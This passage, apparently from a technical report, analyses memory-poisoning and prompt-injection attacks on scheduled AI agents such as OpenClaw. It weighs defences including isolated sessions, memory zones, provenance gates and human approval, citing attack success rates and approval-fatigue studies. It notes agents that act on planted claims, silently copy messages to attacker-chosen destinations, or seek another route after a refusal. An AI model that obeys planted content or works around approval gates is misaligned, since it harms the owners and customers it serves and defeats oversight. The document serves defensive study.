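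The second experiment tested whether the false information would carry over to a new session. After the heartbeat and some unrelated work, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the session and update the memory file. The researchers then opened a new session and asked a question related to the post. A third experiment repeated this with one false post among twenty, while the feed kept growing and OpenClaw trimmed older material from the context as usual. The table gives the results for runs without web search.

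| Request to save | False claim saved, single post | Later answer misleading, single post | False claim saved, one post in 20 | Later answer misleading, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit instruction to update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

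The study's headline figures of 91% and 76% therefore come from the conditions that most favoured the attacker, in which the agent read one selected post and the user then gave the strongest instruction to save. Web search reduced the 76% to 42%. In the more realistic feed, the highest rate of misleading answers was 18%, or 11% with web search. With five agents and nine scenarios, each percentage in the table appears to represent 45 runs, so the apparent drop in the saving rate from 17.8% to 13.3% reflects a difference of only two runs.

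The row of zeros is reassuring for an agent that saves notes only when somebody asks, but many scheduled jobs work differently. If the stored instruction tells the mailbox agent to update its notes after each run, every run includes a request to save. Some OpenClaw configurations also have a model decide what to save before compressing a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a standing instruction, but their results give an owner good reason to avoid a general one such as "save anything useful".

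They also tested a social feed, not email. They judge email a frequent, low-effort way to reach an agent, with potentially critical consequences, but this is a worst-case assessment, not a measurement. For the mailbox agent, the nearest equivalent to a row of agreeing comments might be several customer emails making the same false claim about the refund policy, all of which one outsider could send.

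### What OpenClaw has changed since the heartbeat study

The study used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A change proposed in February and made in a later update removed heartbeat turns from the session record when the agent had nothing to report, so less background material stays in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main weakness remains, because the agent still processes outside content in the same context as the owner's requests.

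OpenClaw later offered a setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, without the conversation history. The manual presented it as optional tuning, and OpenClaw's stated reason for using it was to avoid sending the full history to the model each time. The setting also stops content from a heartbeat from entering the conversation directly, but an owner who wasn't worried about cost might have left it off.

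OpenClaw's later move from heartbeats to ordinary jobs does not automatically isolate runs, because each job's settings determine which session it uses. Owners who had heartbeats before the upgrade should check whether the converted jobs run in the main session.

The experiment's percentages describe the January design and are not estimates for the current software. The shared-session design is still in use, though. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a manual page for the open-source agent Hermes, describes a heartbeat that runs inside the current conversation with its full context. Hermes also has cron jobs, which get a fresh session each time. The manual recommends the heartbeat for monitoring something while the user works in the same conversation, where the shared context is useful.

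### A fresh session for each run

Starting every run in a fresh session removes the influence stored in the previous session's context (M1 on the grid). It would have prevented the direct effect in the first heartbeat experiment, because the owner's question would have gone to a session without the post in its context. Zhang and colleagues suggest isolated heartbeats for this reason but did not test them.

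A fresh session doesn't remove notes, skills, changed files or scheduled jobs. The second heartbeat experiment showed that a saved claim can affect a new session, and a later study provides stronger evidence. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) exposed OpenClaw agents to an attacker's content during one task and then gave them a different task. Between the tasks, it started a new copy of OpenClaw in a new container (an isolated software environment) and carried over only the agent's memory files, without the old conversation history. The attack still succeeded in 372 of 480 trials.

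In two of the four attack scenarios, the agent did the user's task correctly but also sent a copy of the message to an extra recipient or chat channel. In the other two, it used information from a source the attacker had promoted and gave a wrong answer as a result. Extra copies are particularly hard for an owner to notice because the work they asked for appears in the right place and looks correct.

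Isolating runs from each other also doesn't stop one message from affecting how the agent handles others in the same run. If the mailbox agent reads twenty messages in one session, a false claim in the third can affect its replies to the seventeen that follow. A separate session for each message would prevent this, as long as the sessions didn't share notes. But the company would then pay for a run per message, as with an event trigger, and the agent wouldn't see that two customers had reported the same fault. The company might therefore use separate sessions only for messages that could lead to a refund or a change to an account.

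### Read-only memory

Blocking a run from writing to long-term memory stops it from leaving a false note there for the next run, but it also stops the agent from learning things its owner wants it to know. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in its test mode, and a local file store.

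In tests of four models, agents carried out a harmful request in an average of 24.6% of trials when nobody had tampered with their files. After researchers planted material in the agents' memory, identity files or skills, the average rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on which they had altered. For example, a false record of past refunds led an agent to treat a new batch of refunds as routine and issue them without asking.

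Wang and colleagues then told the agents to be cautious about changing their memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval before writing to them. The agents' acceptance rate for planted changes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates also fell by 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 blocked every planted change, but also more than 99% of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted 16.8% of the planted changes.

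This was an instruction to the model, not a technical restriction. An agent with permission to write to a file can disobey or misunderstand an instruction, as happened in the remaining 5%. A read-only permission enforced by the operating system or the agent's runtime would block every write through the restricted route, including legitimate ones.

That drawback is greater for a personal assistant than for a job with a narrow purpose. People want an assistant to learn their preferences, but the mailbox agent needs only a few facts about the company, which staff can maintain, and a record of the messages it has answered. Ordinary code can keep that record as a list of message numbers and times, without storing any customer's words.

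Read-only access has to cover skills as well as notes. Wang and colleagues protected only memory and identity files. In their tests of skills with harmful scripts, the harmful action succeeded in 77% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, because an agent can run a script without reading it first. An unattended job that can't edit its notes but can install or rewrite a skill can still carry outside influence into later runs.

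### Memory zones

Memory zones are meant to let an agent keep learning without giving everything it learns the same authority. Ma and colleagues first tested how much authority a saved note has. They put a harmless writing habit into an agent's memory and gave the agent 30 ordinary office tasks. It followed the habit in 14 of them, although no user had asked for it. A general rule in memory against unrequested additions reduced that to four, but someone had to think of the rule in advance. When the user's request contradicted the note, the agent followed the request every time.

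ZoneClaw, a proposed defence, divides memory into a policy zone, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. The user writes the policy, and no agent can edit it. The trusted zone holds facts the user has confirmed or the system has checked against approved sources. Claims from emails, websites and chats go into the untrusted zone with a record of their source.

The system also divides the agent's work among four processes, each with its own context and tools:

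- The Observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone. It can't send messages or take other outward actions.
- The Gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and the trusted zone. It is the only process that can move a claim into the trusted zone.
- The Planner divides up the user's task using only the policy and trusted zones.
- The Executor carries out the task and also has no access to the untrusted zone.

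Suppose an email claims that the company must send a copy of every reply to an outside archive. The Observer would save the claim, and the Gatekeeper would look for support in the policy or the trusted zone. If it found none, the claim would stay in the untrusted zone, and the Executor would send replies without the extra recipient. A second email confirming the first wouldn't count as support, because it would also be in the untrusted zone.

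Ma and colleagues tested the system in two settings. In the user-triggered setting, a person's chat message told the agent to read the source containing the attacker's content. In the scheduled setting, the same instruction was in a heartbeat file, and a wake-up started the work. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 60 trials for each model and setting, added up from the paper's results for individual scenarios.

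| Model | User-triggered, no defence | Scheduled, no defence | User-triggered, ZoneClaw | Scheduled, ZoneClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 42 | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| All four (of 240) | 191 | 181 | 3 | 3 |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 80% of user-triggered trials and 75% of scheduled trials, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Scheduling the reading task therefore had no clear effect on the attack's success rate. The danger of scheduling is that an unattended job can read outside content often, and a false note can stay in memory for a long time before anyone sees it.

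The two settings differed only in how the agent received the task during which it read the attacker's content. The later task, where the harm appeared, was the same user request in both. The experiment shows that a scheduled job can bring a false claim into memory, but it did not measure what a scheduled job does once the claim is already in memory.

With ZoneClaw, attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, and the agents completed the later task correctly in 458. All six successful attacks occurred with Qwen3.7-Plus, in the scenario where the attacker promoted a false source of documentation. ZoneClaw still let agents save outside claims. In the trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claim reached the untrusted zone in 119 of 120 cases and never reached the trusted zone.

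In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in each of 30 trials and did not promote the attacker's instruction in any of another 30, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. When Ma and colleagues removed the Gatekeeper and copied every observation into trusted memory, attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 for the undefended agent, which suggests that labelling memory as trusted gives limited protection without a check on what enters it.

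Other defences depended more on the form of the attack. ClawGuard, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules for the task, stopped every attempt to add a hidden email recipient in the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the attack that sent a copy to an extra chat channel succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, the same as with no defence. An unfamiliar outside email address looks suspicious by itself, whereas the name of a chat channel can look like an ordinary internal destination.

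Ma and colleagues also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw. One supplied false evidence of approval, and the other split the harmful claim between two messages. Neither succeeded in 15 trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could still be as high as about 20%. Both tests also used the same email scenario and model. The team tested its own defence and adapted the competing ones to the experiment, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

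### What memory zones cost in normal use

In Ma and colleagues' test of the email scenario with Qwen3.7-Plus, ZoneClaw took 2.26 times as long as the undefended agent and cost 1.74 times as much, mostly because it processes its four roles one after another. If the same cost ratio applied to the mailbox job, a run would cost about $0.70 instead of $0.40, and thirty days about $501 instead of $288. The longer running time would matter little for an hourly job but could be annoying in a live conversation.

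ZoneClaw's effect on the quality of normal work is less certain. On 30 office tasks with no attack, the average score was 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10.7 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, so ZoneClaw may not reduce quality at all, or it may reduce it enough for many owners to notice.

Dividing the work among processes can itself cause failures. In one trial, the user had said a chat update needed no further approval. The Planner interpreted this correctly, but the Executor didn't have that part of the conversation and wouldn't post the update without confirmation. In an unattended run, the update would wait until somebody answered.

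ZoneClaw is also a research prototype. It enforces its boundaries by controlling the context and tools each process receives and by adding checks to OpenClaw, not through operating-system access controls. A company that wants strong isolation would need to enforce the same boundaries in its file permissions and tools, particularly if its agents have unrestricted shell access.

### Isolating the mailbox job

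The invented company can get much of the benefit with a simpler arrangement. Each run starts in a fresh session and can read the refund policy but not change it. The agent can't install skills or create jobs, and ordinary code records which messages the agent has answered. If the agent finds something worth remembering, it adds a suggestion to a separate list that no run loads. A staff member reads the list once a week and copies useful, verified facts into the policy file.

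Here, staff do the Gatekeeper's work. They will be slower than a model and may approve a false claim that sounds plausible, but they can call a supplier or ask a colleague before making a change. The agent will repeat some questions until somebody updates the file, which is acceptable because strangers can write to the support mailbox at any time.

The owner's personal assistant needs the same separation. If it can both read notes from the mailbox runs and create scheduled jobs, the health-check scenario remains possible even though the mailbox agent can't create jobs. Keeping those notes out of the assistant's memory prevents this, but it won't help if the owner copies the address from the email and asks for the job directly. In that case, the last chance to catch the problem before the first run is at approval, when the approver can ask who controls the address.

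## Approving a recurring job before it starts

Someone approving a shell command can read exactly what the computer will run. Approving a recurring job is harder because most of the material it will work on doesn't exist yet. If the company's hourly mailbox job sends five replies per run, one approval covers 720 runs and 3,600 replies over thirty days, all to emails that customers haven't written yet.

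The approver can judge the job's definition, and a fault there affects every run. In the health-check attack that Maloyan and Namiot describe, a stranger's address is already in the definition when the agent asks the scheduler to create the job. Anyone who checks the address at that point can prevent all the later reports.

For some jobs, the software requires no further authorization after creation. OpenClaw can store a job that runs a fixed shell command without a model. According to *Cron*, OpenClaw's command reference, the Gateway runs these commands directly, and the approval prompts for an agent's own shell commands don't apply. Anthropic's automated reviewer treats creating a job as risky in itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists installing cron jobs among the actions the reviewer blocks by default, in the same group as disabling logs and installing SSH keys, which give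 lasting remote access.

### What the approver needs to see

The approval request should show everything that determines what the job can do, for how long and in whose name. For the mailbox job, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the mailbox job | What the approver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The full text, with the 14-day refund period | Whether the facts are current and the text names every permitted action |
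| Trigger | Every hour, on the hour | How many runs this makes in a month |
| Tools | Read mail, send replies, read the policy file | Whether the job could do without any of them |
| Destinations | The customer who wrote, and the staff chat | Who controls each address |
| Accounts | The support mailbox only | Whose name the replies carry, and what else the account can reach |
| Expiry | A fixed date | Who will decide about renewal |
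| Spending limit | $12 a day | Whether it is close to the normal cost of $9.60 |
| Sources | The support manager wrote the text; nothing came from email or the web | Whether an outsider supplied any detail |

A job's summary can omit details the approver needs. When an OpenClaw agent lists jobs, it gets each job's name, schedule and last result, but not the instruction or delivery settings, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. The list would show the health-check job as a health check but omit the address it reports to, so the approver has to open the full definition to see that address.

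Even a job's full definition may not show exactly where its messages will go. An OpenClaw job can give its destination as "last", which the software resolves to a specific chat by looking at a session. OpenClaw shows a preview of the result, which the approver should check. With delivery switched off, the agent can still send messages whenever a chat route is available, because it keeps its messaging tool. The list of destinations therefore has to include every place the job's tools can reach.

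The same problem arises in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents on GitHub's automation service. People write a job as a readable text file, and a compiler turns it into a lock file, which GitHub executes. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends reading the lock file to understand the job's actual permissions.

If an agent proposed the job, it probably also wrote an explanation of why the job is needed. The approver should read the job's definition before the explanation, because a persuasive explanation can mislead people. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. That reviewer is a model, so people may react differently.

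The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. Maloyan and Namiot examined the April 2026 versions of OpenClaw and Hermes and found that neither kept source records that its software could enforce. Without such records, the approver has to ask the requester where each address and figure came from.

### Edits that void an approval

An approval should lapse when an edit could make the job do something the approver didn't agree to. Such edits include a new instruction, tool, destination or account, a more frequent trigger, a later expiry, a higher spending limit, and a change of model or session type. For example, a job that moves from fresh sessions to a persistent one starts to carry text from one run to the next. Edits that only narrow the job, such as pausing it or removing a tool, can take effect without a new approval.

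OpenClaw's edit command can change a job's message, model, destination, agent or session separately. One example in the manual redirects a job's output to a different chat without changing its message, so a reviewer who compared only the old and new messages would see no difference.

A job's model or expiry date can change without anyone editing that setting. An OpenClaw job that doesn't name a model normally uses the agent's default, so changing the default also changes the job's model. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an author can set a job to expire seven days after compilation. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, recompiling the file resets that limit, so correcting a spelling mistake and recompiling can also postpone the expiry.

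The scheduler can detect direct edits to a job's definition with a hash, a short value that changes if any of the data it's computed from changes. It would store the hash of the approved definition and compare it with the hash of the current definition before each run. For the mailbox job, the hash should cover any scripts or skills the agent uses. It shouldn't cover the refund policy, which staff need to update, but only staff should be able to edit that file.

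Keeping a job's definition in a file makes changes easier to review, because a reviewer can compare the new version with the old one line by line. GitHub advises teams to treat the workflow file as code and review changes to it. A system can also prevent the agent from changing some settings. Hermes doesn't let the agent's job-management tool change how much reasoning the model does in a scheduled run, because Nous Research considers model configuration the user's decision.

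### Approving a tool, a job or one action

An approval can cover every use of a tool. If the owner clicks "always allow" for the mail tool, the agent can send any text to any address, in this job and perhaps in others. Such approvals tend to be broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands in advance. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python that can run almost anything, which Anthropic considers essentially the same.

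Maloyan and Namiot say in one place that OpenClaw's approval of shell commands applies to the tool, and in another that it applies to the visible command. In neither case does approval depend on where the data in the command came from.

Approving a job definition ties the agent's tools to a purpose. The mailbox agent may send mail, but only as part of this job, on this schedule and under this instruction. The approval is more useful if software enforces its terms. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the definition names the kinds of change the agent may make and can limit their number, for example to three pull requests per run. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can only write proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, separate software discards changes the definition doesn't allow, checks the content, removes secrets and passes on what remains.

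If the job definition allows replies only to the original sender, these checks would stop a mailbox agent misled by an email from sending a copy to an outsider. The agent could still write a wrong answer to a customer, and the approver wouldn't have seen any of the replies.

Approving one exact action removes that uncertainty, because the approver sees the recipient and the text, and the approval permits nothing else. Every action then requires a separate decision, and the approval is useful only if the software can verify that the action it carries out is the one the approver saw.

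### How the provenance gate decides

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate that asks the owner to approve an exact action only when an untrusted source may have influenced it. The gate runs outside the model, in the software that would carry out the action, and works in four steps.

1. **Record the source.** When content arrives, the software records its channel, its sender and the device it came from. The owner decides which combinations of sender and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel, such as email, would also mean trusting every stranger who uses it.
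2. **Carry the record forward.** Anything the agent makes from several inputs inherits the sources of all of them. If it summarises a stranger's email and later uses the summary in a tool call, the stranger remains among the sources. Rewording the email doesn't remove them.
3. **Collect the sources of the action.** When the agent requests an action, the software takes the sources of everything that has been in the model's context since the session began, together with those of the request itself.
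4. **Allow or refuse.** The action goes ahead if the owner trusts all its sources, or if the owner has approved that exact action.

For an action a, the rule is:

Allow(a) ⇔ kind(a) ∈ C and wf(a) and (S(a) ⊆ T or attest(a))

C is a fixed list of action types the gate can check, including sending messages, contacting network addresses and changing the schedule. wf(a) means the software can identify every input and each has a recorded source. S(a) is the set of sources behind the action, T is the set the owner trusts, and attest(a) means a valid approval exists for this action. The software refuses the action unless it can establish every required condition.

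The approval refers to the action by a digest, which is a hash of the action's type, the inputs that influenced it, its arguments, its target, and the owner's identity and device. Before hashing, the software puts the request into a standard form so that different ways of writing the same request give the same digest. Changing even one character of a web address gives a different digest.

The owner approves by issuing a grant, which contains the digest, an expiry time, the issuer's identity and a nonce (a number used only once). The owner issues it from a separate device, over a channel the model can't write to. When the action goes ahead, the software marks the nonce as used, so that the same approval can't be reused before the grant expires.

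In the health-check attack, the owner's request is trusted, but the email's sender is one of the sources of the agent's saved note, so the gate blocks the job. The job could go ahead only if the owner approved the exact request on the separate device, where the outsider's address should be visible. If the agent then changed the address, the digest wouldn't match. If it tried to create a second identical job, the nonce would already have been used.

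### Approving the job does not approve its effects

Maloyan and Namiot state that "Load-time approval does not authorise later effects" when discussing skills, plugins and outside tools, whose actions have to pass the gate again when they run. They don't extend the statement to scheduled jobs, but the same follows from their design, because sending a message or contacting an address requires its own check however the run started. A grant to create the mailbox job would let the scheduler store it but would not permit any of its 3,600 replies.

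This gives strong protection but makes the gate impractical for the mailbox job as it stands. Every reply depends on a customer's email, and the company can't trust customers in the sense the gate requires, so each of the 120 daily replies would need its own grant. The gate also counts everything in the session's context, so one email from a stranger makes every later action in that session need a grant, even an unrelated message to staff. Starting fresh sessions would limit this effect, but each reply would still need a grant.

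Jobs that use only trusted sources would need fewer approvals. A daily report based on the company's own sales database could run for months without another approval, provided that the owner trusts the database and everything else the agent reads. For the mailbox job, the company has to choose between approving each reply and giving a weaker standing approval for some kinds of reply.

The gate also depends on the owner's judgement, since it would allow the health-check job if the owner typed in the outsider's address themselves. Maloyan and Namiot also acknowledge that a harmful action may look harmless on the approval screen. They would show the person everything the digest covers, but accept that people make mistakes when reading long requests.

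### How much of the gate exists

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* is a position paper with working sample code, and nobody has measured how well the gate protects a live agent. The code comes with 42 tests. Twenty-three check the decision rule, including attempts to reuse a grant. Thirteen only confirm that the OpenClaw code behind the argument is at the locations cited in the paper. Three replay the attack in a simulation, and three connect the gate to simplified copies of OpenClaw's scheduling functions. In these tests, the gate blocks the health-check job and allows a job based only on the owner's request.

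The full design needs ten hooks, which are points in the agent's software where the gate can record sources or check an action. Maloyan and Namiot built five of them, covering incoming messages, writing to memory, reading from memory, tool calls and changes to the schedule. The missing ones would cover creating and loading skills, shell commands, file changes, and outgoing messages and network traffic. The sample code can refuse a new job, but it can't yet check the emails an approved job sends.

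The paper also proves, under seven assumptions, that any action the gate allows has only trusted sources or a fresh grant for exactly that action. One assumption is that every relevant read and write goes through a hook. Maloyan and Namiot say that ensuring this requires a sandbox around the agent. Without one, a skill could bypass the gate by contacting the network directly.

OpenClaw's maintainers had declined an earlier proposal for similar defences because it lacked evidence. The planned larger study would provide some by comparing attacks with and without the gate, and by testing 50 ordinary tasks to see how much useful work the gate blocks.

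### Manual approval in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June (GitHub, 2026), offers approval at several points, and their names can be misleading. For example, GitHub says that write operations "require explicit approval through safe outputs", which means that the author lists the permitted operations in the job definition. This doesn't require a person to approve each operation, but a person always has to review and merge the agent's pull requests.

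The `manual-approval` setting makes each run wait for a person's approval before the agent starts. It uses an environment, a named set of protection rules that GitHub originally built for releasing software. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an environment can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one of them must approve the run. An optional setting prevents people from approving runs they started. The job can't use passwords or other secrets stored in the environment until a reviewer approves the run.

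Approving each run of a recurring job before it starts requires 24 decisions a day for an hourly schedule. The reviewer decides before the agent has read anything or proposed an action. This approval is useful for deciding whether the job should run now, for example during a software release, but it is a poor way to find a bad reply.

Approval can also come after the agent has done its work. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* shows an environment attached to an output, so that a sensitive result, such as starting another workflow, needs approval before it takes effect. The reviewer can then judge the specific result. If the company's mail system offered the same arrangement, the agent could prepare a refund at night and a staff member could approve it in the morning.

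Administrators can bypass an environment's rules, including these approvals, unless someone turns that ability off. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so a small company with private code may not be able to use them.

A newer feature for GitHub Issues, where teams track bugs and tasks, looks similar but does not reliably block unapproved changes. The agent rates its confidence in each change. High-confidence changes take effect immediately, and the others wait for a person's approval. GitHub (2026) warned that "Approvals are a workflow convenience, not a security control." An agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. And because the agent rates its own changes, a mistake it is confident about takes effect without approval.

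### Owner-only scheduling in OpenClaw

OpenClaw requires administrator rights to create, edit, remove or manually start a job, according to its command reference. People can also manage jobs by asking the agent in a chat. In September 2026, OpenClaw accepted these requests only from administrators using its own web interface. By October, it also accepted them from chat users listed by name as owners in its configuration.

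Each management request made through a chat uses a grant that works once, expires after 60 seconds and is valid only for the current run. Just before saving a change, OpenClaw checks that the chat user is still on the list of owners. This prevents an agent from using the authority of one conversation at a later time. The scheduler also logs each request and whether it succeeded.

The grant resembles the one Maloyan and Namiot propose, but it establishes only who is making the request, so it wouldn't stop the health-check attack. The agent could also misunderstand a legitimate request and edit the wrong job within the 60 seconds. To approve a job's content, an OpenClaw owner has to open and read its definition.

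OpenClaw limits what an approved job can do later. A job created through a chat keeps the tool restrictions that applied to its creator at the time, and it doesn't gain an administrator's rights if one edits it. For jobs that use OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, OpenClaw checks the account's access at each run, so saving the setting doesn't grant access that the account lacks or has since lost.

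### How well people review what they approve

Approval fatigue means that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from Anthropic, which used them to argue for replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer. It first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe and a careful person would accept those too.

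An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

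The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. At least for obviously dangerous commands, an inattentive person added very little to a good filter.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in the session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for much of the drop, but some of it may be due to differences between people who get through 50 prompts quickly and those who don't.

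The study may exaggerate the problem for a real owner. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. The test also used shell commands, and staff may be better at noticing a wrong refund period in an email than a programmer is at noticing a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

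Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users weren't assigned to these modes at random, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

People seem to engage more with a complete proposal than with a single command. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Approving a job definition is more like approving a plan, which is a reason to put effort into the initial request. But users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice an unfamiliar web address in the middle of one.

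Automated reviewers can wrongly infer that a user has consented to an action, a mistake that also matters for standing approvals. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but hadn't mentioned overwriting its history. Vague job instructions can lead to the same mistake. "Keep the mailbox tidy" could seem to permit deleting messages, so the instruction should specify whether the agent may delete them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

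### One hundred and twenty prompts or one approval

The mailbox job runs 24 times a day and sends five replies each time. If the company required approval for every reply, staff would have to answer 120 prompts a day, which would take an hour at thirty seconds each. The 40 replies from the runs from midnight through seven in the morning would wait until somebody arrived.

Suppose one reply a day is wrong and could be anywhere among the 120. If staff caught errors at the testers' rates, with 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the other 70, they would have about a 10% chance of catching it:

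(50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05) / 120 = 0.10

After thirty days and thirty hours of work, they would have stopped about three of the thirty wrong replies. The real number could be much higher or lower, since nobody has measured this for customer emails. A standing approval would take only a few minutes to give, but it would stop none of the wrong replies before they went out. The table compares these choices with two others, assuming that six replies a day involve a refund.

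| What staff approve | Decisions per day | What they see first | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 120 | The exact text and recipient | An hour a day, quick answers at night and, probably, careful reading |
| The start of every run | 24 | That a run is due | Unattended operation, without seeing any reply |
| The job, once | 0 after the first day | The job definition | Any chance to stop a wrong reply before it goes out |
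| The job, once, and every refund | 6 | The definition and each proposed refund | Advance review of the other 114 replies |

The last choice suits the mailbox job best. Six decisions at two minutes each take twelve minutes a day, and staff can compare each refund with the order. Reducing prompts isn't enough, though, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about five times out of six. Where a rule can be written down, ordinary code should enforce it before a person gets involved. The company's payment software could reject any refund requested more than 14 days after the purchase, leaving staff to judge whether the complaint is genuine.

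## Keeping approval gates in force in every run and every sub-agent

The company has approved its mailbox job on the condition that a member of staff decides every refund. This condition is easy to apply in a live session, where the agent asks and somebody answers. A scheduled run may start in a new session with different settings and nobody to ask, so a gate that worked in the owner's test may be missing when the job runs overnight.

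Claude Code can apply different approval rules on the same computer, depending on how it is started. According to Anthropic, an interactive terminal session now starts in auto mode, where a classifier reviews risky actions. If the operating system's cron starts the program with `claude -p`, which takes one prompt and holds no conversation, the run starts in Manual mode. Claude Code then blocks any action that needs approval unless the owner has approved it in advance. A desktop job has its own permission mode, which follows the owner's general settings unless the owner changes it.

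Cloud sessions silently ignore two permission modes set in an owner's settings file. One skips permission checks, and the other refuses everything the owner hasn't already approved. An owner who chose the strict mode for local work therefore doesn't get it in the cloud.

### Four responses to a prompt that nobody answers

The software can refuse the action, wait for an answer, apply a rule the owner set earlier, or let an automated reviewer decide.

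Refusing an action that needs approval is the safest option for that action. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode turns every permission prompt into a refusal, so the run never waits. OpenClaw also refuses a shell command by default when it has no approval interface to send the request to. The mailbox run would send its ordinary replies and leave the refund undone. But the model receives the refusal and continues, and it may try another way to do the same thing. Claude Code doesn't stop a `claude -p` run even after repeated blocks.

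The owner also needs to find out about the refusal. OpenClaw detects a blocked command from the structured error the command returns, not from the agent's own statement that it was blocked, and doesn't record the run as a success.

A run that waits for approval leaves the decision to the owner but can hold up other work. Anthropic lists "the previous run was still in progress" among the reasons a desktop job may skip a run. If the three o'clock mailbox run stalls and nobody answers until eight, the runs at four, five, six and seven may not happen, which would delay 20 replies. Some outside tools require a person's answer on every call and offer no "always allow" button, so a job stalls every time it calls one.

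In OpenClaw, the person may answer too late. An isolated agent job without its own time limit ends after 60 minutes of wall-clock time, which probably includes time spent waiting for approval. Even if the run is still waiting at eight, the customer may have withdrawn the request, or a colleague may have already paid the refund.

A rule set earlier avoids both delays, but it applies to actions that nobody has reviewed. Choosing "always allow" for a desktop job saves the approval with that job, and the owner can later review and revoke it. The allow rules in the owner's personal Claude Code settings also apply to the job. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python program, until the session leaves auto mode. Manual mode keeps them in force, so a Manual-mode run started by cron would block very little if the owner has a rule that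 allows every command.

An automated reviewer can judge each action in context, but it makes mistakes, as Anthropic's tests showed. Those tests used coding work, so they don't measure how well a model would judge refunds. If the reviewer gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

The table applies the four responses to one night at the company. The eight runs from midnight through 7 a.m. send 40 replies, about two of which involve a refund.

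| Response | The two refunds | The other 38 replies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Staff handle them in the morning | Go out on time | Nobody notices the refusal, or the agent works around it |
| Wait | Wait for staff | Some may be late | Staff approve a request that is out of date |
| Apply an earlier rule | Go out at once | Go out on time | Nobody has checked either refund |
| Automated reviewer | A model allows or refuses them | Go out on time | Wrong decisions, at an unknown rate |

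Software can also wait briefly for an answer and then refuse the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, if Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody does, Claude Code refuses the deletion and lets the agent continue. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. This lets a user who is present decide, while delaying an unattended run by a few minutes at most.

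For the mailbox job, refusing refunds during the run is the best of the four options, as long as the agent records each one as a proposal for staff. A refund can wait until morning without harm, and the other replies don't have to wait for it.

### The rule for inheriting permissions

A run should be able to do only what the job's approval covers, what the job's owner may do now, and what current policy allows. All three conditions have to hold, so the permitted actions are the intersection of three sets:

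Allowed(run, t) = J ∩ O(t) ∩ P(t)

J is the set of actions in the approved job definition. O(t) is what the owner may do at time t, and P(t) is what the company's policy allows at that time.

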